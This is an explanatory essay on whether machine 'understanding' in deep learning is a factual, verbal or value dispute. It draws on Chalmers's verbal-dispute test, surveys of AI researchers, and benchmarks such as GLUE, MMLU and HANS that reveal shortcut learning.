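# Can "Understanding" in Deep Learning Be Defined Well Enough to Argue About?

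## When a disagreement about understanding is about facts and when it is about a word

Machine understanding, a topic in artificial intelligence (AI), philosophy and cognitive science, concerns whether an artificial system can understand something, such as a language or a medical case, and what that would take. Most of the current argument is about deep learning, the family of methods behind chatbots, image recognition and protein structure prediction. Sceptics hold that these systems only match patterns in their training data. Defenders reply that the systems handle many tasks they were not trained for, and that some degree of understanding best explains this. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, finds that the two sides largely talk past each other because they have no agreed idea of what understanding is. If so, some of the disagreement is about the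 word "understanding" rather than the machines, and it would help to know which part.

### Some basic vocabulary

A machine learning system is a program that improves at a task by adjusting itself to data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules a programmer wrote. It computes a function f_θ that maps an input, such as a picture, to an output, such as the label "cat". The θ stands for the system's parameters, the numbers that change during training until the outputs are close to the desired ones. A neural network arranges its parameters in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the parameters, adds others, and passes the result through a simple function, most commonly one that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. In Freeborn's example, the network takes a picture of 28 by 28 pixels as a list of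 784 numbers and outputs a probability that it shows a cat.

Engineers train a system on one part of their data, the training data, and hold back the rest, the test data, until training is over. Generalisation is success on cases that were not in the training data. Memorisation is success that depends on storing particular training examples. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to score and compare systems. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, recall that models scored close to 100 per cent on the early language benchmarks much sooner than researchers had expected, and soon did the same on the harder benchmarks that replaced them.

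A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words. A model of English, for example, should give "salt and pepper" a higher probability than "salt and computer" (Trott, *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, 2022). Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers then train them further to follow instructions. Researchers were surprised that a task as simple as next-token prediction produced systems that can do so many different things, and much of the debate about understanding is now about LLMs.

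### Two systems and a falling object

The quarrel can arise over much simpler systems. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two programs that take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP contains a table of how far an object was observed to fall in one second, two seconds, and so on. EQUATION contains the formula d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds it returns 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so the stored measurements can be more accurate for times that appear in the table. On the same test, LOOK-UP answers 83 per cent of the questions correctly and EQUATION 76 per cent.

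Two scientists accept all this and have the same information. Dr Benchmark thinks the score is at least part of what understanding is, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Decode thinks a score is only indirect evidence of understanding, and that EQUATION understands more because its formula captures something about how the data were produced that the table contains at best implicitly.

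Chen and colleagues propose treating understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and specifying both before arguing. "GPT-4 understands logic problems" could be a claim about the trained network alone, about the network when a person gives it step-by-step hints, or about the network and the person as one unit. "Language" as a target could mean word meanings or English syntax. The target may also affect which notion of understanding applies, since understanding a programming language and understanding a person are perhaps different kinds of achievement.

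The next step is to choose an account of understanding. An ability-based account defines understanding by what a system can do, while a model-based account defines it by what the system has inside, such as a representation of the target's structure. Either account can include an origin requirement ("etiology-based" in the literature) that the system acquired its ability or inner model through the right causal connection to the target. Either can also include an experience requirement ("phenomenology-based") that the system has relevant subjective experience.

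On a model-based account, Dr Decode is right. The two programs can return identical answers when the time is in the table and friction is negligible, but only EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time. One problem for this account is that a system may contain the right representation and not use it. Chen and colleagues ask what we would say of someone whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Most people would hesitate to say that person understands the law.

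An ability-based account favours LOOK-UP only if the ability in question is scoring well on that one test. If the table lists whole seconds only, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives 30.6 metres. An ability-based account that counts generalisation therefore also favours EQUATION, and Dr Decode could adopt it without changing the verdict. It is still hard to decide how much ability to infer from a finite number of trials. EQUATION's success in a vacuum might show some understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Its failure to predict how a feather falls in a breeze would count against the broader interpretation.

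Under an origin requirement, whether a system understands something depends on its history. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapist that has come to know a patient called Alex. Another Alex, whom the system has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Many people would say that the system understands only the Alex it met, although its present abilities and internal state fit both equally well. By the same reasoning, if LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, the table has a direct tie to objects falling through air and might count as understanding a narrow target, but it would be too generous to say that it understands gravity. The example doesn't specify EQUATION's history, though the fit between formula and world is good evidence that measurements shaped it at some point. A formula that someone had typed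 at random would fail the requirement however well it predicted.

Requiring subjective experience for understanding does not separate the two programs, since nobody supposes that either feels anything. The requirement is more appealing when the thing to be understood is love or grief, or when we compare a fluent speaker of Chinese with someone who composes Chinese replies from a rule book, as in John Searle's Chinese Room. Whether LLMs understand can depend entirely on this requirement. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, an essay directed against Searle, grants that the answer depends largely on whether one defines understanding as entailing subjective experience.

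The next step in the framework is to check the evidence against the account before deciding whether the system understands the target. The main thing to check is whether the evidence constitutes understanding or only indicates it. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing over whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr M has decoded inner layers that correspond to key features of anxiety, and Dr A has excellent benchmark scores. Dr E appeals to the system's training and its interactions with the world, and Dr P to what it does or does not experience. On a model-based account, Dr A's scores are only indirect evidence of what is inside the system. On an ability-based account, the scores come much closer to constituting understanding, while Dr M's decoding only indicates it. Designing a separate benchmark for each account would not help, because a benchmark measures performance regardless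 of what its designer intends it to represent.

### Taking the word away

David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) describes a way to test whether a disagreement is only about a word. The parties stop using the word and state their claims in other terms, and if the disagreement disappears, it was verbal. Chalmers begins with an example from William James, in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The dispute is about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north, then east, then south, then west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, so once someone distinguishes the two meanings, there is nothing left to argue about.

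In this procedure, the parties stop using the contested word, so they do not need to define it, which is often hard. They then look for a sentence without the word that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. As a rough test of whether it is part of that dispute, settling the new sentence either way should lead reasonable parties to agree about the original one. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead. For example, people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can still disagree about whether he used a knife on his ex-wife. If they find no such sentence, the dispute was probably verbal. People who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using the word "planet".

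As the story stands, the dispute between Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode is verbal, because they disagree only about how to apply the word "understands". Both accept that LOOK-UP gets more answers right on this test, and that EQUATION contains the law and copes with times missing from the table. The dispute would become factual if Dr Benchmark expected LOOK-UP to win again on a new test full of times missing from the table. The two would then be predicting different scores, and they could run the test.

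They might protest that they still disagree about which of these properties is *really* understanding. Chalmers anticipates this protest and doubts that the remaining disagreement matters much. They could call the high score understanding-1 and containing the law understanding-2, and agree on everything about each. They would then disagree only about how a community uses the word, or what its everyday concept covers, which linguists and psychologists can study. Chalmers recommends asking what roles one wants understanding to play, and which property can play each of them. Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is correctly judged "merely verbal", the right thing to do is to declare it over.

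Chalmers also points out that this is too quick in some cases. The choice of word matters when something depends on it. Whether an act counts as "torture" may be a verbal question at one level, but the label changes how people treat the act, so there is a real question about what we ought to call torture. Other words, such as "ought" and "conscious", are so basic that no others can express the disagreement, and Chalmers calls disputes over them bedrock disputes. If we ban "conscious" from an argument about mice, only near-synonyms such as "has experiences" remain, but it would be hasty to conclude that the argument was empty. Not everyone accepts that bedrock disputes exist. On Daniel Dennett's view, once we have settled what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, no further question about its consciousness is left.

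The exception matters for the experience requirement, which can lead to two different kinds of argument. If people agree that a chatbot feels nothing but disagree about whether understanding requires feeling, their dispute may well be verbal. It is a bedrock dispute in Chalmers's sense if they agree that understanding requires feeling but disagree about whether the chatbot feels anything.

A post on the online forum LessWrong applies something close to this method to LLMs. *Whether LLMs “understand” anything is mostly a terminological dispute* appears to date from about 2023. Its author suspects that people who say "LLMs understand" run together at least four claims:

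1. The model's parameters encode an algorithmic representation of the particular thing in question.
2. They encode a far more general ability to reason, strong enough to model many things with no obvious connection, this one among them.
3. The model has that general ability and also, in some way, distinguishes its map of the world from the territory.
4. The model has that general ability and can also reason slowly and explicitly, as people do when easier methods are not good enough.

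The author thought the first claim was pretty obviously true, and cited networks that had learned modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock), the board game Othello, and mazes. They would not bet against the second claim, and thought the third and fourth had not come true yet.

None of the four claims contains the word "understand", and people can still disagree about every one of them. By Chalmers's test, then, the disagreement is more substantive than the post's title suggests. The post partly concedes this, adding that such arguments "could in principle be resolved with empiricism". Part of the disagreement is still terminological, since someone who affirms the first claim and someone who denies the fourth will sound like opponents but may agree about both. The post's verdict on the fourth claim, "not yet", has since become outdated. Keller and Eisenmann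 describe reasoning models, which developers train to produce intermediate tokens about a problem before they respond, and which do better on tasks involving logic. In 2025 LLMs reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One can still ask how closely such working resembles human reasoning, but "not yet" was a factual claim that could go out of date in a way that a choice between two meanings of a word could not.

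Whether a disagreement is "mostly terminological" also depends on who is arguing. The post's author admits to speculating about what other people mean without having checked. Chalmers holds that two people can have a verbal dispute over a sentence while another two have a substantive dispute over the same sentence. In Trott's account, supporters of the "duck test" hold that a model that behaves as though it understands language does understand it. Those who take the view Trott calls "axiomatic rejection" hold that LLMs lack some necessary condition, so if an LLM passes a comprehension test, the test must be at fault. Another benchmark result would settle very little between these two camps. To make progress, they would have to say what the missing condition is and whether anything could show that a model had met it. Trott, who leans towards the duck test, asks the other camp to do this.

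### Whether anyone needs the word

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) deny that the question is merely verbal, because people use the idea of understanding to decide when to trust a machine. They imagine a doctor who has consulted an AI model about a puzzling patient and received an intriguing diagnosis. Suppose she gives up the word and thinks only of pattern-matching. She still has to decide which pattern-matching deserves her trust. A 95 per cent benchmark score is not enough to tell her, since a trustworthy and an untrustworthy model could both have one. A record of success on similar patients would be better, but which patients count as similar depends on the causes of this patient's disease, which she is still trying to find out. So she has to ask about the process behind the answer: whether it responds to the causes of the disease, whether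 it would hold up if irrelevant details changed, and whether it fits with what the model says about treatment. Queloz and Beckmann observe that each of these questions corresponds to something philosophers have already proposed as the mark of understanding, so the doctor has brought the concept back "in all but name". They call this the reintroduction argument.

This is a good argument that there is something real behind the word "understanding". Chalmers's test supports the same conclusion, since the doctor's questions can still be asked without the word. It is a weaker argument for keeping the word. Suppose a sceptic grants that some models track the causes of disease and trusts those models accordingly, but declines to call this understanding. Queloz and Beckmann would say that the sceptic has effectively conceded the debate. One could equally say that the two sides now agree about the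 models and how far to trust them, and disagree only about the word.

Their further proposal does not depend on being right about that point. Since the answer varies with one's conception of understanding, they say, people should ask which conception is best for AI systems. Replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose is called explication, a term that comes from Rudolf Carnap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1950 description of it as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". The new concept has to be precise, and close enough to the old one to replace it for the intended purposes. It should also be fruitful, meaning that it supports general statements, and otherwise as simple as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* stresses that Carnap's priority was to build new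 concepts, and that he analyzed old ones mostly as a preliminary step.

Analysing ordinary usage is different from explication, and it fails for different reasons. An analysis of how sailors once used the word "fish" is wrong if it leaves out whales, because the sailors counted whales as fish. Zoologists leave out whales on purpose, so an objection to their concept would have to show that it is bad for zoology, not just that sailors talk differently. P. F. Strawson thought explication was beside the point for anyone who wanted to understand the everyday concept. He may be right about such a person, but it is less clear that the doctor, who has a decision to make, is one. Freeborn, whose definition depends on a system having an adequate internal model of its target, offers it as an explication and not as an analysis of the ordinary concept, so the test is whether it serves its purpose.

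Chen and colleagues offer no explication of their own and endorse no existing account. This invites the objection that a list of senses may show Dr M, Dr A, Dr E and Dr P exactly where they disagree without giving any of them a reason to change position. They reply that the choice of account depends on what the system is for. If an AI system is a tool, performance may be all that matters, which supports an ability-based account. If it is an object of study, as when researchers examine a chess program to learn about winning strategies, a model-based account may serve better. For AI systems that act as therapists, teachers or companions, origin and experience plausibly matter more.

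This answer works when a system has one purpose and everybody agrees on it, but often neither is true. A therapy chatbot is both a tool and a social partner. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI psychiatrist with the power to prescribe drugs for anxiety, and expect people to disagree over whether to allow it because they weigh the same facts differently. They compare this to arguments about algorithmic fairness, where conflicting definitions of "fair" led to opposite conclusions and a public dispute. Calling something a tool also settles less than it seems to. The doctor's model is a tool, but on Queloz and Beckmann's argument she still needs to know about its internals. A defender of the ability-based account can reply that she looks inside for evidence that the ability will hold up on a new patient, so the internals indicate understanding but don't constitute it.

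People's purposes give them a reason to prefer one account over another, but also something else to disagree about. A dispute over machine understanding can therefore be about a fact, a word, or what matters. It is about a fact if the parties still expect different things of the system's behaviour or its insides after they stop using the word "understanding", as when Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode predict different scores on a new test. It is about a word if they agree on all of that and no decision depends on the label. It is about what matters if they agree on the facts but differ over which should count, for instance in deciding whether to trust a system or let it treat patients. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode might agree on every number and still advise an engineer to install different programs, because one cares most about accuracy on familiar cases and the other about not failing on new ones.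 A single argument can combine these kinds of dispute. Disputes over whether a machine has experiences are about facts if Chalmers is right about bedrock, and about words if Dennett is right.

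## Why many AI researchers avoid the word "understanding"

Many researchers who build or study AI systems prefer not to say whether the systems understand anything. The unease goes back at least to 1976, when the AI researcher Drew McDermott published *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a comic attack on bad habits in his field. One was giving routines, the parts of a program that each do a particular job, names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A routine's name makes no difference to how it runs, and McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what a programmer hopes the code will do.

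McDermott argued that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and is most likely to mislead himself. He suggested giving the loop a neutral name, G0034, and then seeing whether the researcher could convince anybody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Suppose the loop looks up each word of a sentence in a dictionary and copies the entries into a form. A reader who sees the name UNDERSTAND may assume that the program has grasped the sentence, while a reader who sees the same program named G0034 has to judge it by the looking up and copying. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, who wrote an appreciation of the paper 33 years later, notes that McDermott admits to the mistakes he ridicules.

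The renaming resembles Chalmers's method of giving up a contested word, but McDermott lets the researcher use the word again once there is an argument for it. Readers need some idea of what the parts of understanding are to judge that argument, and they can't get it from a neutral name. Two people could agree about every line of G0034 and still reach different verdicts, as Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode did about LOOK-UP and EQUATION.

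Alan Turing saw a similar problem with the word "think". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought it dangerous to define "think" by its normal use, because the answer would then depend on something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but still expected that by the end of the century the use of words would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

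People can test how well a machine plays the game, but only those who accept the game as a fair replacement for the original question will treat the result as an answer to it. Someone who believes that thinking requires experience could watch a machine win every round and be no closer to knowing whether it thinks.

### Andrew Ng's answer

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, writes in *Does AI Understand the World?*, a letter to its readers, that as a scientist and engineer he has avoided asking whether an AI system understands anything. No widely agreed scientific test can tell a system that really understands from one that only appears to, so he considers the question philosophical rather than scientific. He thinks the same is true of consciousness. He still believes that LLMs build complex enough models of the world that he is comfortable saying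 they understand it "to some extent".

Ng's main evidence is Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, whose internal activity appeared to represent the position on the board. This supports using "understanding" in a model-based sense, for one system and one narrow target. It has no bearing on whether the network has experiences, and someone who imposes an origin requirement could ask whether lists of moves are the right kind of connection to the game. Ng has "little doubt" that LLMs also build world models from human text, but the Othello study can't establish this because it concerned a different system and target.

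Ng also notes that a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can follow instructions in other languages. On an ability-based account that counts generalisation, this is direct evidence of some understanding. Ng uses it less directly, arguing that the behaviour is very hard to explain unless the model understands the world. A simpler explanation might be that the model represents instructions in a way that doesn't depend on the language, which would tell us more about its grasp of language than of the world. Freeborn warns that whether an LLM understands human language is a separate question from whether that gives it a wider understanding of the world, and that the two need different evidence.

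Ng's caveat and his answer are more compatible than they seem. Whether a network represents an Othello board is a scientific question that researchers can investigate without agreeing on a test for understanding. But further experiments on the network won't settle whether representing the board is enough for understanding, because that depends on which account of understanding one adopts. A sceptic who accepts the experiment but insists that understanding requires experience would disagree with Ng only about the word, provided both think the network feels nothing.

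### Reasons for leaving the word out

Ng avoids the question because there is no agreed test, which is a common reason. Keyon Vafa, who studies how to evaluate AI models, says in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* that there is "definitely no consensus" on what it would even mean for something to understand. A definition would not automatically provide a test either. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a definition for LLMs that implies an obvious procedure, asking the system every question within some scope. A patient tester could do this for the 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, but the scopes that interest people are much larger and often infinite, so in practice nobody can verify the criteria with certainty. Explanations help because they effectively answer many similar questions that nobody asked. If a system explains how to carry digits, the tester learns what it would do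 with other sums, as long as the explanation describes what it actually does.

The lack of an agreed test is a good reason not to claim without qualification that a system understands, but it can't be the whole explanation for avoiding the word, because researchers use other words that also have no agreed test. In a survey by Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, 62 per cent of respondents believed that no existing test adequately measures intelligence. Yet 300 of the 303 people who completed the survey answered a question about whether current LLM-based systems are intelligent.

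Some researchers avoid the word for fear of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to things that aren't human. Murray Shanahan argues in *Talking about Large Language Models* that people should not unthinkingly apply to AI systems the intuitions they use with one another. If they do, they may, among other things, expect human-level performance on tasks where a system can't match humans. Mitchell and Krakauer recall in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (2023) that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled people into believing that it understood them. Researchers now call the tendency to attribute understanding to machines the Eliza effect.

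Whether the word "understands" misleads people is partly a factual question. One could test it by describing the same system to two groups, using the word with only one of them, and comparing how much each group trusts the system's answers. If the word did mislead people, researchers would still have to decide whether its convenience was worth the harm. That part of the dispute is about what matters, as in Chalmers's example of "torture".

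Avoiding the word can also mislead people if they take it to mean that models don't understand. Keller and Eisenmann discuss opponents of anthropomorphism who argue that, because next-token prediction is simple, memorised patterns explain LLM behaviour better than cognition does. They reply that this argument rests on misconceptions about optimisation and cognitive capacity. They want people to acknowledge the differences between humans and LLMs without ruling out AI cognition in advance.

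Past overclaiming is another reason for caution. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt criticize "suggestive definitions", technical terms whose everyday meanings carry connotations that nobody has argued for. Their examples include "thought vectors", "consciousness prior", "curiosity" and "fear", the last of which Lipton admits he introduced. Once such a term has a technical meaning, later papers confuse readers whether they keep the term or replace it. "Language understanding", once a grand challenge for AI, has come to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets, and redefining an unsolved task as an easier one in this way can hide a lack of progress.

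"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" doesn't ask researchers to give up all suggestive language, and it accepts that a properly qualified comparison can be a useful source of ideas. Its examples also show that technical terms can be ambiguous. "Generalisation" has a precise technical meaning, but researchers also use it for success on a different population, or for results that carry over from an experiment to the real world. Someone who confuses these meanings will overestimate what a system can do. Replacing "understanding" with "generalisation" may therefore just replace one ambiguous word with another.

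The remaining reason is that the question seems irrelevant to engineering. Philip Agre, who wrote about AI as a former insider, described this attitude in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* in the late 1990s. He observed that little of the field's daily work depends on whether computers can think, and that AI people mostly treat such questions as "an annoying irrelevance". But in his account they still use words for thinking, because the practical aim of AI is to build systems whose workings people can describe with verbs such as "reason", "plan" and "choose". A researcher picks such a word, defines it formally and builds a system that fits the definition. Critics who dislike the definition are free to propose another and build their own working system.

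Agre thought this use of vague words made methods look more widely applicable than they were and made it harder for designers to imagine alternatives, though he did not think it was conscious deception. The engineers he describes still use the words but have stopped asking what they mean, which is close to the habit McDermott attacked.

One version of the engineer's attitude is sensible. Stratos Idreos, a computer scientist who also appears in the Harvard article, expects specialised models to help find treatments for rare illnesses without having any idea what an illness is. He considers such models useful and leaves open whether they understand anything. However, as with the doctor in Queloz and Beckmann's example, dropping the word "understanding" doesn't remove the need to find out whether a model will remain useful on a disease unlike those in its training data.

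### Asking researchers directly

According to Mitchell and Krakauer, AI researchers until recently agreed that their systems did not understand data in the way humans do. Face recognition software, for example, does not understand that faces are parts of bodies, or what it means to "face" an unpleasant situation. LLMs ended this agreement. Some researchers now hold that these networks truly understand language, though not yet at a human level, while others hold that they cannot, however fluent they are, because they have no experience or mental models of the world.

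In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that works on getting computers to handle human language. In May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, they asked respondents whether they agreed with the statement "Some generative model trained only on text, given enough data and computational resources ..." Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or weakly, but could not choose a neutral midpoint. Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed.

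Mitchell and Krakauer base the result on the 480 people who completed the survey. The published percentages cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 per cent of everyone who qualified. The even split also depends on who answered. In the United States 61 per cent agreed, compared with 31 per cent in Europe, and Americans made up 58 per cent of respondents but only 35 per cent of the membership of the field's professional association. Men agreed more often than women, by 58 per cent to 37.

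Answering "yes" to this statement only requires believing that some text-only model, with unlimited data and computing power, could understand language in at least one non-trivial sense. Read literally, a "no" means that no such model could understand language in any such sense, and it is unlikely that half the field meant something that strong. The survey's instructions suggest a better reading, because they deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to answer according to how they thought the community *should* use the word. One person could then say yes because they define understanding by ability, and another could say no because they think it requires experience, even if both expected exactly the same of future models. They could also differ over what counts as trivial.

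Agreement rose to 67 per cent when the model could also learn from images or other sensory data. At least about 16 per cent of respondents therefore rejected understanding for a text-only model but accepted it for a machine with other inputs, so they can't have been objecting to machines as such. They may have held something like an origin requirement, or expected images to supply information that text lacks. Only 36 per cent agreed with another statement, that text-only tests could in principle measure how well a model understands language. Some respondents therefore thought that a model could learn to understand from text, but that its performance on text would not be enough to measure its understanding. That view is hard to reconcile with a purely ability-based account of understanding, which is the kind that benchmarks suit.

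The answers also suggest that the question matters to engineering, because opinions about understanding were related to opinions about what to build. People who thought text-only models could understand language were less likely to think that solving some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure (a correlation of −0.38, on a scale from −1 to 1). They were also less likely to think that the field focused too much on making models larger (−0.35). These correlations are moderate and don't show which opinion came first.

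Mitchell and Krakauer separate several questions that the survey statement combines:

1. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in LLMs, because they are not the kind of thing that can understand?
2. Do LLMs form something like the concept-based mental models that are central to human understanding, even without physical experience?
3. If they don't, can enormous systems of statistical correlations produce abilities that are functionally equivalent to human understanding?

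The second and third questions are largely factual, though researchers would have to say what they mean by "concept" and "equivalent." The answer to the first depends more on which account of understanding they choose. Even if the answer to the third is yes, people could still disagree about whether to use the word "understanding," and Mitchell and Krakauer themselves suggest that it might make sense to speak of a new, nonhuman form of it.

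In a newer survey, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer and colleagues asked researchers in several fields, including NLP, machine learning and neuroscience, to tick the criteria of intelligence that they thought current LLM-based systems lacked. Only 36 per cent ticked language understanding. Højer and colleagues see a change since the even split of 2022, and they may well be right, since a question about existing systems should be harder to answer favourably than one about possible systems. But an unticked box is weak evidence that a respondent thinks current systems understand language. In the same survey, 47 per cent did not tick embodiment, defined as being situated in a physical environment, which a chatbot plainly lacks. The survey is also out of date, because it closed months before LLMs reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad.

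### Whether the argument moved elsewhere

According to Freeborn, machine learning researchers often avoid the word "understanding" because they find it too vague, but still care about it. He suggests that this concern has often been "displaced" onto proxies, which are narrower, more testable concepts that researchers argue about instead. He discusses at length the debates over whether systems generalise or merely memorise, and whether they extrapolate beyond their training data or merely interpolate within it. He thinks each debate captures part of what people want to know, which is whether a model has learned real structure.

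Some cases fit the diagnosis well. Ng avoids asking about understanding and looks for a world model instead, but then uses what he finds to answer the question about understanding. Vafa says there is no consensus about understanding, then judges models by whether they reliably demonstrate a world model. Højer and colleagues removed language understanding from their main analysis because it had no clear definition, and kept generalisation, which they had defined.

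Many researchers still use the word freely. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) reports on the first 100 abstracts from that year's main NLP conference. Of the 81 about language models, 32 used anthropomorphic terms, and "understand" was a recurring example. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) found that such language was becoming more common in computer science abstracts. *AnthroScore* (2024) points out that "natural language understanding" has been the standard name for the parts of NLP concerned with meaning for decades. When Michael and colleagues offered "question is ill-posed" as an answer to their statements about understanding, only 3 to 5 per cent of respondents chose it, although many complained about the missing definition.

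These findings refute the claim that the field as a whole avoids the word. They are weaker evidence against Freeborn's claim, because people can use a word every day without discussing what it means, as Agre's engineers did. The phrase "language understanding task" in an abstract may be only a label, and word counts can't distinguish that use from a considered claim that a model understands something.

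Showing that the concern was displaced would require evidence about why researchers took up the narrower questions. Freeborn argues from the content of the debates, which shows that they are relevant to understanding but not that they replaced an argument about it. Researchers have other reasons to care about memorisation. A model that stores private documents is a problem whether or not it understands them, and statisticians worried about overfitting long before LLMs existed. Interviews would help, as would a study of papers that raise the question of understanding in their introductions and then test something narrower. The evidence would be especially strong if researchers changed their minds about understanding when a narrower dispute was settled. If they accepted that a network generalises but still denied that it understands, for the same reasons as before, then they had probably not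 been arguing about generalisation.

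## Tests that carry the name of understanding

Many researchers prefer not to say that a model understands anything, but several well-known tests have "understanding" in their names. The most prominent are GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, and models have surpassed the human score on all three.

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, dates from 2018 and combines nine tasks on short English texts. In one, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another, whether a film review is positive. In others, it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, or whether one follows from the other. Alex Wang and colleagues, who assembled GLUE, thought language technology should work for more than a single task. They took their best model's low score as a sign that the field needed better general systems for understanding language. Human annotators later averaged 87.1 out of 100.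 By July 2019, a model called XLNet had scored 88.4.

Many of the same researchers followed it in 2019 with SuperGLUE, eight harder tasks that they intended as a "hard-to-game" measure of progress towards general-purpose language understanding. One task is to work out what a pronoun refers to. In an example of this kind from Trott, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it, and the verb determines whether "they" refers to the councilmen or the demonstrators. People scored 89.8 on SuperGLUE. Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 in January 2021, but the researchers who built it wrote that it was by no means at the human level of language understanding, because people can solve a new kind of task with little or no demonstration.

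MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, tests knowledge at least as much as language. Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2020 as a measure of a model's "academic and professional understanding". It has almost 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, virology and elementary mathematics. Guessing gives a score of 25 per cent, and non-specialists recruited online scored 34.5 per cent. GPT-3, the largest model the researchers tested, scored 43.9 per cent. They estimated that experts would score about 89.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini Ultra narrowly passed that figure in December 2023.

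None of the three is now much use for telling which model is better. The leading scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE levelled off just above 91, and those on MMLU reached the low nineties. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 6.5 per cent of the MMLU questions contain an error, which leaves little room for higher scores. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) lists MMLU among the saturated benchmarks.

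Chen and colleagues point out that researchers who use a benchmark usually attribute understanding of something larger than the benchmark itself. Even if understanding is defined as an ability, a model's answers to 16,000 questions are only a sample from which people infer a wider ability. That inference can be wrong, because the model may have seen the questions in training or found a shortcut to the answers.

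### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data without being what makes the answer right. Geirhos and colleagues made the term standard in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They give the example of a network that recognises cows in ordinary photographs but misses a cow on a beach because it has learned to rely on grass. They recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its success equally well.

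McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen looked for such a shortcut in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They studied models trained on MNLI, the largest of GLUE's datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. In some of its training examples, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The second sentence follows from the first in 2,158 of these examples and does not in only 261. A model could therefore do well by answering "yes" whenever the words overlapped, regardless of their order.

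The HANS test checks whether models judge that one sentence follows from another because the two share words. It contains 30,000 new sentence pairs with overlapping words, generated from templates. In half of the pairs the second sentence follows from the first, and in half it doesn't. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". The strongest of the four models tested was BERT, which got about 84 per cent on MNLI. All four were nearly perfect on the pairs where overlap gives the right answer, but on most types of pair where it gives the wrong answer, they did far worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

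In a later study, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only random details such as the order of the examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on MNLI, but their scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object, as with the doctor and the actor. The MNLI scores did not show which copies distinguished the subject from the object.

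Niven and Kao examined a test of argument comprehension in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). Each question gives a claim and a reason, and the model has to pick which of two statements connects them. In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right answer is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best score was 77 per cent, only three points below the average for people without training in logic.

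Niven and Kao were suspicious of this result and found that the word "not" helped predict the right answer. It appeared in just one of the two statements in 64 per cent of the questions, and in those questions the statement containing it was right 61 per cent of the time. There were other similar cues. BERT could get 71 per cent when it saw only the two statements, without the claim or reason, and so had no argument to comprehend. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each question with the claim negated, so that the other statement became the right one. Every statement was now right once and wrong once, which made the cues useless. BERT's best score fell to 53 per cent and its average to 50, which is chance.

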